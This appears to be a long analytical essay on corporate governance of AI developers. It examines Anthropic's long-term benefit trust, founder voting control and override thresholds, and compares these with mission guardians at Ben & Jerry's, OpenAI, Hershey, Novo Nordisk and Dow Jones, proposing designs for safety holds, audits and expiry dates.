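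The founders together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares. A company value of about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies roughly 18 billion shares in total, so the founders own a little over 9% of the company. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund hold about a third of all shares, as Class N stock. Excluding those shares, the founders hold about 14% of Class A, or slightly more if other partners' Class N shares are also excluded.

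| Votes that count towards 85% | Founders' part | Can the founders block alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Class F and Class A | More than 50.1% | Yes |
| Class A only | About 14% or slightly more | Very nearly, perhaps yes |
| Class A and Class N | A little over 9% | No, but they could with Amazon or Google |

If the Class F share counts in a vote to override the trust, it gives the founders 50.1% of the votes. They can then block any override, because everyone else together can reach at most 49.9%. The founders could also pass an override more easily than if only Class A counted. They would need another 34.9 points from Class A, which is about 70% of its votes. Since they already hold about 14% of Class A, they would need roughly two-thirds of the other Class A holders, compared with about five-sixths if only Class A counted.

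Unvoted shares make the threshold even harder to reach if it applies to all shares rather than to votes cast. About 12% of Airgas's shares went unvoted in the September 2010 contest. With the same turnout at Anthropic, 85% of all shares would be nearly 97% of the votes cast.

On these figures, investors who disliked a safety delay would have almost no chance of overruling the trust, though the early worry was that they could do so on terms nobody had published. The more serious problem now looks to be that shareholders could hardly ever remove a trust that had gone wrong. Jesse Fried similarly complained to Fortune (2026) that Ben & Jerry's independent directors "couldn't easily be removed" however much damage they did.

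### Who must agree to what

The rules look different depending on whether someone wants to change the people, end the trust or stop a model.

| Decision | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Remove a director from one of the trust's three ordinary seats | The trust |
| Remove the designated director without cause | The trust, plus either the nominating committee or a majority of staff votes |
| Replace a trustee | A majority of the trustees, after notice to the nominating committee |
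| Dissolve the trust after founder control ends | Holders of 85% of ordinary shares, or the trust and the board together |
| Stop a release | The chief executive, or a majority of the board |

Before the listing, the charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. The trust's stock could convert to ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. From this, loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, a separate and private document. A second private contract, the voting agreement, also bound the trust and might have limited whom it could appoint.

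Secrecy is the criticism Anthropic could answer most easily. Four days before the company filed its listing documents, Bilanz reported that the trust's terms were still undisclosed. The filing then summarised many of the rules, but outsiders need the full agreement to know, for example, what happens if the committee rejects a candidate, the staff agree with the committee and the seat stays empty.

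Publishing the terms would also make the trust stronger. An investor or executive who can't tell how far the trust's powers go has more reason to test them, and a trustee who wants to resist needs a published rule to point to. There is no obvious safety reason for keeping such terms private.

The last row of the table is the weak one. The trust's other rights would help only if a dispute lasted long enough for the trust to change the board. Anthropic has a board committee on safety and risk, whose two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, hold seats that the trust fills. This gives the trust a route to safety information, though neither man made his career in AI. No published rule requires Anthropic to get the committee's approval before a release. The simplest improvement would be to require that approval, with a short automatic delay if the two members disagreed.

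### Once the founders have gone

The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in their group for 90 days. The founders can also choose to give up control starting ten years after the listing, in late 2036 at the earliest. Either way, Class A holders would then elect the three directors the founders now elect, and the trust would still elect the other four.

At that point the board splits into three classes of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. With seven directors, the classes would presumably have two, two and three members, so a challenger would need two annual elections to win four seats. But shareholders can elect only three directors as long as the trust exists, so a challenger couldn't gain a majority even by winning all three. The staggered terms are mainly a reserve defence in case the trust is gone too.

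The timing of Anthropic's staggered board is a little odd. Takeover defences seem to help young, innovative companies most and to become costly as companies age, but the staggered board will take effect only after most of Anthropic's founders have left. It will protect whichever directors are in office then. In the filing that KSL quotes, the company said its aim was to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

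Anthropic's suppliers Amazon and Google together hold 28% of the company in non-voting Class N stock, which generally converts to voting Class A stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Such sales would not affect the founders' 50.1% today, but after the founders' share lapses, they could help an investor build a large voting stake quickly.

Anthropic has also considered what would happen if the wrong people gained control of the trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. That is a modest safeguard, because someone who could choose four directors could easily find four who would balance profit and public benefit differently.

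### Three disputes in 2026

The trust had just gained the right to a board majority when Anthropic faced its hardest decisions so far. In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, the company had published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which made training stronger models conditional on stronger safeguards. The original text, as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fall behind. Employees had told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast.

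In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while less careful rivals carried on. The earlier policy required the board to consult the trust about changes but not to get its consent, and there is little public evidence of what the trustees advised. The trust's fourth director didn't join the board until April, so its appointees could not have outvoted the other directors. They may also have agreed with the change, since a safety body can reasonably think that an unconditional promise to stop would hand the lead to someone worse.

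An oversight body could have held the company to the old policy only if it could veto amendments. The trust apparently had no such veto. Anthropic could have given it one without involving the trustees in daily management, but the trust could then have kept a badly written rule in force.

Later that February the pressure came from a customer, the Pentagon, which demanded that the armed forces be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose and set Anthropic a deadline. The company refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. The refusal came at a real commercial cost. But Dario Amodei announced it, and nothing public suggests that the trust had to push for it.

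Anthropic's share classes would have done little to stop Amodei from giving in to the Pentagon if he had wanted to. The Pentagon was threatening the company's business, not trying to buy shares or elect directors, and it could have made the same threat to any board. At most, the trust could have replaced directors who supported a deal, and it would have had only days to do so before the deadline.

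In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) recounts that the founders cited the decision to limit Mythos Preview in their letter to investors accompanying the listing, and wrote that Anthropic keeps the option of moving more slowly for safety's sake, even if this weakens its competitive position.

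This is the most encouraging of the three cases, because the company gave up sales of a finished product for about two months. Withholding the product also had some commercial appeal, since the selected organisations got early access to a powerful tool and Anthropic got credit for restraint. But the founders describe slowing down as an option rather than a duty, and they decide whether to use it. Mowshowitz, reading the same filing, thought Anthropic would not slow the general pace of frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too.

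In both cases of restraint, the chief executive favoured caution, so the trust had no reason to use its powers. Its supporters could argue that it should work this way, because executives who know that outsiders choose most of the board will avoid decisions those outsiders would punish. That may be right, but a management team that was cautious anyway would have behaved the same way. Minutes of the trust's meetings, or even a yearly list of the questions it had put to the company, would help distinguish between these explanations.

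## Ben and Jerry's and other companies with mission guardians

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians of a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, has by far the longest history. Its independent directors have been in an open fight with the company's investors since 2021, while Anthropic's trust has not yet had one.

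### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978, and after it went public in 1984 they kept control through special voting shares. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 and, to get the deal, accepted a board it could not control.

Ben and Jerry's board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and elected their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could have one of them removed. But Vermont law lets the shareholders of a closely held company limit its board's powers, and this board had only those listed in Unilever's agreement.

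| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Finances and operations | Unilever and the chief executive |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility", working with the chief executive |
| Licensing and use of the brand | The chief executive, but the board could block what it reasonably judged to harm the brand's integrity |
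| Charitable giving | The board |
| Anything else | Unilever |

The directors could therefore forbid some things but could carry out very little themselves, because every employee reported to the chief executive.

For two decades the board and Unilever settled their differences in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected that it would devastate the local economy. The board also backed flavours that supported progressive causes, which probably cost Unilever little and may have helped sales. But relations were often tense, and the directors considered suing more than once.

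### The fight over sales in Israel

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, including in the territories Israel occupied in 1967. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales there. Anuradha Mittal, who ran the nonprofit Oakland Institute, became the board's chair in 2018, and in 2020 the board told managers to plan a withdrawal from Israeli settlements. A change to Zinger's licence that October excluded the occupied territories, but he kept selling there. Israeli law bars a company from refusing customers because of their location, so he apparently couldn't stop without leaving Israel altogether.

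On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced over Unilever's objections that it would end sales in the occupied territories and let Zinger's licence expire at the end of 2022. The statement also said the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had inserted that line against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it.

The backlash fell mostly on Unilever. At least six American states used laws against boycotting Israel to order their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor, bought shares in the company, advised its chief executive to end the boycott and joined its board in July 2022.

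By then Unilever had bypassed the directors. In June 2022 it settled with Zinger by giving him everything he needed to run the business in Israel and the occupied territories permanently, including the rights to the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic. This meant he no longer needed a licence that the board could refuse to renew.

An AI company could get round a safety veto in much the same way. If a committee could stop the company from releasing a model, but managers could still sell the model to a partner that released it under another name, the veto would protect nobody. A veto over releases should also cover transfers of the model.

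The directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever agreed to make two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent, and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The directors won money for causes they favoured, but Zinger kept the business. Unilever then rejected the first groups that Mittal picked, and an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking payments and censoring statements about Gaza. They later also accused it of suppressing criticism of Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's.

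### How the owner replaced the board

In December 2025 Unilever finished moving its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws as it took over. One change limited directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Another required directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign it. By late January 2026, only the owner's two appointees were left on the board.

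The 2000 rules did not let the owner remove any independent director. Magnum got around this by changing who was eligible to serve. A charter that protects safety directors from removal would therefore also need to bar new qualifications during their terms unless the directors agreed.

The independent directors could enforce little of the bargain in court. On August 21, 2026, the federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. He reasoned that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the company's charitable foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments.

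The agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's itself to a court order if Unilever broke the terms, but the owner appoints the company's chief executive, who has little reason to seek one. An oversight body needs either the right to sue in its own name and money for lawyers, or an outside enforcer. OpenAI's safety committee at least has two state attorneys general as outside enforcers.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch* that Cohen called the appointments improper and part of an attempt to undermine the company's social mission, while a spokeswoman said they gave the company the governance that the merger agreement required. Mirza (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* that the new directors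 have experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech. They may well prove independent, though they know how their predecessors lost their seats.

The foundation used to receive about $5 million a year from the company. Unilever stopped the payments in 2025, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight during an audit. The foundation will suspend its work on December 31, 2026, unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). Magnum says it is "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). Under the 2000 agreement, the company was to keep giving to charity for at least ten years, so much of the money since 2010 may have depended on goodwill.

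Magnum has accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behaviour as chair (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

None of this has visibly hurt Magnum's sales, which rose 12.1% to €2.51 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Neerman 2026, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*). Ben & Jerry's founders want the brand back. In the autumn they were exploring a deal with an executive from the investment firm KKR to separate it from Magnum, according to KSL's *Ben & Jerry's explores deal with KKR executive*.

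### Why guardians might do too much

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because a company needs money from investors and work from staff who own shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that guardians can also do too much, because nobody can vote them out or pay them for doing well. A company that aims for profit can reward managers with shares, but it has no comparable way to measure and reward "benefit to humanity".

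Suppose guardians are considering a public stand. If the owner accepts it, the mission gains 10 points. If the owner fights back and wins, the mission loses 5. With a 30% chance of the first outcome and a 70% chance of the second, the mission loses half a point on average. Guardians who also get 2 points of satisfaction from taking the stand will still go ahead. They give no weight to investors' losses. Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors either misjudged the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

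Fried and Reiter call the worst outcome "double trouble", in which guardians hurt investors and set back their own aim. At Ben & Jerry's, they say, the directors cost Unilever's investors dearly, and Zinger, who had needed a licence, ended up owning the business. At OpenAI, the directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 nearly wiped out the investors. Altman returned, most of those directors left, and several safety-minded researchers later left too. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to people with money at stake would have caused either crisis.

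They expect few companies to appoint guardians in future, at least without an override like Anthropic's. They also think guardians at one or two AI companies would do the public little good, since rivals without guardians would take up any profitable project the guardians refused. But they accept that guardians can work well for decades, and say they don't know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's guardians had less protection.

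### How far two cases can go

Two failures in two cases are weak evidence of how often such arrangements fail. If only 30% of them ever failed, two picked at random would both fail 9% of the time. Fried and Reiter also defined their category after both crises had happened, and their result depends on which companies they excluded, such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose guardians mostly want profit too. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement ran for 21 years before it publicly broke down, longer than most AI companies have existed.

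The losses to Unilever's investors are hard to attribute to the directors. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the news report they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of stock, less than a tenth of 1% of Unilever's value of about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive announced in 2022 that he would retire, but that also followed his failed attempt to buy a consumer health business from the drug company GSK.

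Even a large loss wouldn't prove that the arrangement failed. Unilever had agreed that the directors could put the social mission first in some matters, and keeping any such promise will cost money when the mission conflicts with profit. Fried and Reiter concede this, so their case depends on the claim that the guardians also damaged the social mission.

That claim depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the directors had done nothing, Zinger would probably have renewed his licence and kept selling in the same places. Their decision removed their chance to end the licence later, when Unilever might have been less hostile. That loss matters, but it is smaller than "the opposite of their mission" suggests. A fair account of the mission would also include the Waterbury factory and whatever else the directors won in private.

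Fried and Reiter have another objection, which may be stronger. They argue that a stand on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict did not fit the company's "historical social mission", to which the merger agreement tied the directors, or the charter's description of that mission as "nonpartisan". If they are right, the directors went beyond their remit, and an early ruling on its scope might have prevented much of the fight. An AI safety committee could face the same problem if it tried to use a power over "safety and security" to block, say, a military contract that its members disliked.

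Unilever's own choices also shaped the outcome. Its chief executive at Ben & Jerry's added the promise to stay in Israel, and Unilever handed the business to Zinger instead of waiting for a court to decide whether the board could end the licence. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), by contrast, argues that the structure left the mission exposed to a parent company that nobody could check. On this view, the directors had too little power, and the remedy would be to give them more. Fried and Reiter could answer that stronger directors would have cost investors more, and both claims may be true.

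The OpenAI case is no easier to interpret. The directors testified that they fired Altman mainly because they couldn't trust what he told them. It is also unclear whether OpenAI is less safe as a result, because it lost researchers but later gave its safety committee real power over releases.

Fried disclosed that he had worked as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration arising from one of the disputes in the paper. He did not say which dispute it was or which side he worked for. His involvement is a reason to check the paper's evidence with some care, especially about motives, but most of its account of events rests on contracts and court filings.

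The warning that guardians can do harm by overreaching as well as by giving in still holds, but how often they do so is unknown.

### Guardians who want the company to make money

Fried and Reiter contrast OpenAI with two companies whose controlling owners mostly want profit. A charitable trust holds roughly 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income from the company to run a school for needy children. In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk and spends its share of the profits largely on medical research. Both bodies choose their own members, but they need money from the companies to pursue their aims, so they have much less reason to fight other shareholders.

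Even so, the Hershey trust has faced great pressure. In July 2002 its trustees announced that they might sell the company to diversify the school's wealth, and the shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. People in Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs, and the state's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block a sale temporarily. In September the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum company Wrigley and gave up the plan. The shares fell to $65.

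Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, who studied these price movements in 2008, estimated that stopping the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust itself. Their estimate covers only shareholders, not whatever the town gained by keeping the company. Investors could not have voted out the trustees, but the trustees gave way within two months under pressure from a state official and a hostile town. OpenAI's Foundation also answers to state attorneys general, who can hold guardians to their duties but are also politicians who need to please voters.

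The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control more forcefully. Shares in Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, had lost more than half their value after mid-2024 as the American rival Eli Lilly took market share. In October 2025 the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how quickly to replace directors, and the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors said they would leave. The foundation held about 77% of the votes, enough to decide the vote on its own. At a meeting on November 14, shareholders elected a new board led by Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and had once been the company's chief executive.

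The change took less than four weeks, whereas a challenger facing a staggered board would need at least a year. So a protected owner isn't necessarily passive. But the foundation stepped in because the company was falling behind commercially, which also worried most other shareholders, so the episode doesn't show that a foundation would act as quickly to stop a profitable product.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein's review found that Danish companies owned by foundations perform about as well as others. In 2018 Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and three colleagues reported that these companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other Danish companies. Thomsen and Christa Børsting had also found that they kept employees longer and paid them better. This looks a little like the quiet life that economists found at American companies after anti-takeover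 laws, but without an obvious loss of profit.

The survival figures can overstate the benefit of foundation ownership, because founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded. Suppose 1,000 companies start up, 100 of them last 40 years, and founders then give ten of the survivors to foundations. All ten foundation-owned companies have lasted 40 years, compared with about 9% of the other 990, even though the foundations did nothing to keep them alive. Comparing companies of similar age and size reduces this problem, but founders may still give foundations the companies they expect to last.

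Henry Hansmann and Thomsen avoided part of this difficulty by comparing foundation-owned companies with each other. They found that companies did better when the foundation kept more distance from management, for example by having fewer people on both boards. The link may not be causal, because better-run foundations may also keep more distance. But the finding counts against OpenAI's structure, in which the two boards largely overlap, and Novo Nordisk has now reduced the distance too by giving its foundation and company boards the same chair.

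### A committee that heard too late

In 2007 Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*. The family that controlled Dow Jones feared that Murdoch would interfere with its news coverage, so he agreed to a special committee of five outsiders. News Corporation could not appoint or dismiss the paper's top editors without the committee's approval.

In April 2008, about four months after the takeover, the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, agreed to resign. The committee found out only afterwards. It complained publicly that the company should have involved it earlier, but it could not use its veto over dismissals because Brauchli had agreed to leave. A month later it approved Murdoch's choice of successor, Robert Thomson.

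The committee could have rejected Thomson, but only by leaving the paper without an editor until Murdoch proposed someone else. It could act only on formal events, and managers controlled their timing. A safety committee at an AI company could face the same problem if its power is to approve the dismissal of the head of safety. The chief executive could avoid a dismissal by offering the head of safety a generous payment to resign, and perhaps to stay silent. The committee would be better placed if the head of safety couldn't leave the post before talking to its members in private, and if the company couldn't pay for silence about safety.

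### Restraint, conflict and irrelevance

Investors could not simply vote out the guardians in any of these cases, so protection from removal can't explain why the results differed so much. The cost of what the guardians wanted and who controlled the means of doing it explain more of the difference.

| Guardians | Was their aim costly to investors? | Who could get round or resist them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
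| Ben & Jerry's directors, 2000–2020 | Usually not very | Unilever, but it seldom had reason to | Restraint |
| Ben & Jerry's directors, from 2021 | Yes | Unilever, which ran operations | Conflict |
| OpenAI's directors, 2023 | Potentially ruinous | Staff and Microsoft | Conflict |
| Hershey's trustees, 2002 | No, a sale would have paid them | The state and the town | Retreat |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025 | No | Hardly anyone | Guardians prevailed |
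| Dow Jones committee, 2008 | Possibly | Managers, by arranging a resignation | Irrelevance |

Mission guardians showed restraint when their aims cost investors little. That restraint could not last at Ben & Jerry's, because the directors chose their own successors and could take up new causes, and the contract defined their mission loosely. The chair and the subject changed between the Waterbury factory and the dispute over Israel, while the rules stayed the same.

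Conflict followed when guardians made a demand that would hurt the business and depended on other people to carry it out. The Ben & Jerry's directors needed the cooperation of a chief executive whom Unilever had appointed, and OpenAI's directors needed that of staff who preferred Altman. Both boards could start a crisis but lacked the power to prevail in it. The Dow Jones committee never reached the point of conflict because it learned of the decision only after the people involved had settled it.

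AI safety decisions don't fit the Danish pattern well, since holding back a finished model usually costs investors money. A short delay is closer to the low-cost requests that Unilever accepted for twenty years. A permanent ban on a profitable model would be more like the decision on Israel, and managers would have a strong incentive to find a way around the board, as Unilever did by selling the Israeli business to Zinger.

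## Keeping mistaken decisions correctable

Owners and managers tend to bypass an oversight body when they have no accepted way to overrule it. For example, Unilever gave away its Israeli ice cream business, and Magnum later changed the rules on who could sit on the Ben & Jerry's board. An oversight body may last longer if others can openly correct it, but any process for overturning mistaken decisions can also be used to overturn sound ones.

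### When holding firm pays

The rough test for insulation also applies to a hold, which is an order to delay a model. Making a safety body more likely to maintain a hold is worthwhile only if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, where *q* is the chance that the body is right, *L* is the loss that a justified hold prevents, and *C* is the loss that a needless hold causes.

Suppose the body is right 60% of the time (*q* = 0.6), a correct hold avoids a loss of $10 billion (*L* = 10), and a mistaken hold costs $4 billion (*C* = 4). On average, a hold that stands then avoids $6 billion in losses and costs $1.6 billion, for a net gain of $4.4 billion. If the body is right only 20% of the time, the same hold avoids $2 billion and costs $3.2 billion, for a net loss of $1.2 billion. Insulation that raises the chance of holding firm from 30% to 80% would therefore add an average of $2.2 billion in the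 first case and lose $0.6 billion in the second.

A body can pass this test and still be worth less with insulation if insulation makes its members careless. A body with a *q* of 0.6 that holds firm 30% of the time is worth 1.32 for each hold it orders. Suppose insulation raises the 30% to 80% but lowers *q* to 0.35. Each hold the body maintains still does 0.9 more good than harm on average, but the body is now worth only 0.72 for each hold it orders. A company would need to track how often its overseers were right, which is hard when they make only a few decisions a year.

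A time limit on each hold lowers *C*. If the cost of 4 comes from an eight-month hold at 0.5 a month, a needless hold that lapses after two months costs 1. Even the body that is right one time in five then does more good than harm, because each hold avoids a loss of 2 on average, while needless holds add an average cost of 0.8. This assumes that justified holds still avoid the whole loss, because the company fixes the model within two months or the body renews the hold. It also assumes that every month costs the same, but the first two weeks may cost the most if a rival is about to launch.

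### Stopping and approving

If a board holds back a model needlessly, the company can still release it later, but it may be unable to undo a dangerous release, especially if it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

An entrenched body that keeps approving unsafe releases is therefore worse than one that keeps blocking safe ones. Staggered terms, for-cause removal and secure funding protect both kinds of body equally. The lax body will probably also last longer, because managers, staff and investors get the releases they want and have no reason to complain.

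One precaution is to let the body stop a release but never approve one. If it raised no objection, the chief executive and directors would still have to decide whether to release the model, and either could refuse. A captured body would then be useless rather than harmful, unless managers treated its silence as proof that a model was safe.

A company could also give each of two separate bodies the power to stop a release. Suppose each catches 60% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, only 16% get past both, and if managers capture one body, the other still catches 60%. But two bodies would also stop more safe models. If each wrongly stops 10% of them, together they stop 19%.

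Protection could even depend on how members vote. For example, a rule could prevent members from being removed for a year after they vote for a hold, and make members who approve a model easier to remove. But a member who feared removal might then vote for a hold just to keep the seat.

### Removal, override and lapse

For-cause removal covers misconduct but not honest mistakes, so a member who misjudges every model stays until the term ends. A charter can widen "cause" to include neglect, such as failing to read test reports. Yoshino and Lemos want oversight bodies to have a duty to act, and breaching that duty would be a natural ground for removal. Removal for neglect is one of the few ways to correct a lax body. A broad definition of cause also gives managers more pretexts for removing members, so someone outside the company should judge each case.

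Fried and Reiter accept that a supermajority override, such as Anthropic's "kill switch", makes guardians less able to protect their mission as well as less able to harm investors. Investors lose the same sales whether a hold is justified or needless, so their votes will depend mostly on how much it costs. A low threshold would therefore put the most expensive holds at risk, whether or not they were mistakes. A threshold as high as the 85% reported for Anthropic's trust would correct very few mistakes. At any threshold, investors have little reason to dismiss a body that approves everything.

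If holds lapse unless the body renews them, a mistaken hold can end without anyone having to get it overturned. However, managers can try to stall until a hold expires. If a hold lasts 30 days and they take 25 to hand over the test results, the body has only five days to study them. The countdown should therefore pause while the body is waiting for information from the company. The body can also start renewing holds out of habit, which the company could discourage by requiring more votes for each successive renewal.

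### Reasons, audits and courts

Yoshino and Lemos argue that publishing decisions creates precedents and lets outsiders criticise the decisions. If the body also had to explain why it allowed a major release, outsiders could spot decisions that were too lax as well as those that were too cautious. But a full account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon could itself be dangerous, and managers could use that danger as an excuse to publish almost nothing. The body could publish a summary and give the full version to a government agency.

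Members who write for the public may also choose the conclusion that is easiest to defend. Yoshino and Lemos also recommend a standard that the company can't change at its convenience. Such a standard would make it harder for members to choose that way, because readers could compare the decision with it.

Auditors can check whether the published reasons were true. Two independent accounting firms must audit the Bank of Canada every year, a requirement that no other Canadian state-owned corporation faces (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, 2025, *Don’t Take It for Granted*). Auditors of a safety body could re-test some of the models it had let through. Suppose it let through twelve models in a year, three of which it should have stopped. Auditors who re-tested four of the twelve at random would find at least one of the three about 75% of the time, if their tests were reliable.

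An audit like this comes after the release, and the company may choose friendly auditors. Auditors will also find it harder to judge holds than releases, because nobody can observe what a held model would have done if released.

Courts and attorneys general can make a company obey a hold, as California and Delaware could at OpenAI under their agreements with the company. A judge can tell fairly easily whether managers ignored a valid order, but not whether a model is dangerous. Court cases are slow, so a quick order that keeps a hold in place is probably more useful than a final judgment. An attorney general doesn't need to own shares to act, but may be running for office, as Pennsylvania's was in the Hershey case.

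### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends someone's special powers unless others agree to extend them. Most of the relevant evidence comes from dual-class companies, where founders or other insiders hold shares with extra votes. In 2017 Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that this control should not be permanent. A founder's vision tends to be worth most while the company is young. Founders tend to sell shares over time, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes.

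Bebchuk and Kastiel doubted that founders would voluntarily give up control once it had become harmful. Suppose that equal votes would raise the value of a $10 billion company by $500 million, and that control is worth $100 million to the founder. A founder with 40% of the stock would gain $200 million from equal votes and might agree. One with 10% would gain only $50 million and would refuse, even though the other shareholders would gain $450 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed letting founders' extra votes expire after a set number of years unless the other shareholders voted to extend them.

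Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, tested the idea on American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. They matched each of 563 dual-class companies with a single-class company of similar size in the same industry that had listed within two years of it. Where several companies qualified, they chose the one with the closest profitability. At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's Q of 3.20, about 14% above the single-class average of 2.81. The premium then shrank and had become a discount by about seven to nine years after listing.

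Other details fit Bebchuk and Kastiel's explanation. The early premium came mainly from dual-class companies still run by founders under 50. Insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 35% in about four years, while the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the stock kept growing. Companies where the gap widened lost much more value than those where it didn't. Yet only 18% of the dual-class companies switched to equal votes within nine years.

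The companies had chosen their own share structures, though. Investors may have been so keen on some companies that the founders could insist on extra votes, and the discount may have appeared later because that enthusiasm faded. In two of three further checks, the discount appeared only after nine years or more. Cremers and colleagues suggest holding any expiry vote no earlier than the seventh year.

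Takeover defences also tend to help young companies and hurt older ones. *The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Johnson, Karpoff and Yi, 2021) studied 2,283 companies without dual-class shares. It found that one extra defence was associated with about $23 million more in company value at listing, but $41.5 million less among companies that had survived for ten years. The reversal also appeared among the 544 companies that lasted at least that long, so it wasn't only because some kinds of company dropped out of the sample. It was strongest at companies that never changed their defences.

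Johnson and colleagues blame changes that tend to come with age, such as less dependence on a few big customers and more cash for managers to waste, rather than age itself. That explanation supports critics of fixed dates. In *The Problem of Sunsets*, Fisch and Solomon (2019) argue that powers should instead end after events that make them harmful, such as a founder selling most of their stock, handing it to someone else, or leaving. The time limits companies choose range from three to twenty years and look arbitrary. Workday, a software company, listed in 2012 with a 20-year limit, although one of its founders was already 71.

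Fisch and Solomon also warn that a fixed date creates a "sharp cliff", a phrase they take from the law professor Jack Coffee. Founders who are about to lose control have a reason to use it for their own benefit, for example by selling the company on terms that favour them. Fisch and Solomon don't trust large investors to vote for an extension even when one would help the company. By 2018 only three companies had reached such an expiry date, too few to show how often these problems occur.

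R Street Institute's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019) opposes a compulsory seven-year limit on such structures, partly because it could end a useful one too soon. In a comment on a CFA Institute page, Bernard Sharfman says that his reply to Bebchuk and Kastiel rests on the skew in share returns, where a few companies make enormous gains. If ending founder control added 1 unit of value at each of 99 companies but lost 200 at the hundredth, a compulsory expiry date would cause a net loss of 101 even though it helped almost every company.

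Powers could also fade gradually instead of expiring all at once. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Sunset Clauses Can Soften the Negative Effects of Tenure-Based Shareholder Voting* (2025) describes simulations of loyalty shares, which give long-term shareholders extra votes. Adding expiry clauses reduced voting control at large companies by only 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points a year, a rate that would leave an entrenched founder in place for decades.

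The case for an expiry date looks stronger for the founders' voting control of Anthropic than for its trust. The founders have 50.1% of the general vote but a little over 9% of the stock, a gap of about 41 percentage points. The average gap in Cremers and colleagues' sample was about 23 points eight years after listing. Anthropic's gap will widen as the founders give shares away, although the trust's right to elect most of the board limits what the founders can do with their votes. If Anthropic followed the average pattern, founder control would start to reduce the company's value between 2033 and 2035, but the founders can keep control beyond 2036.

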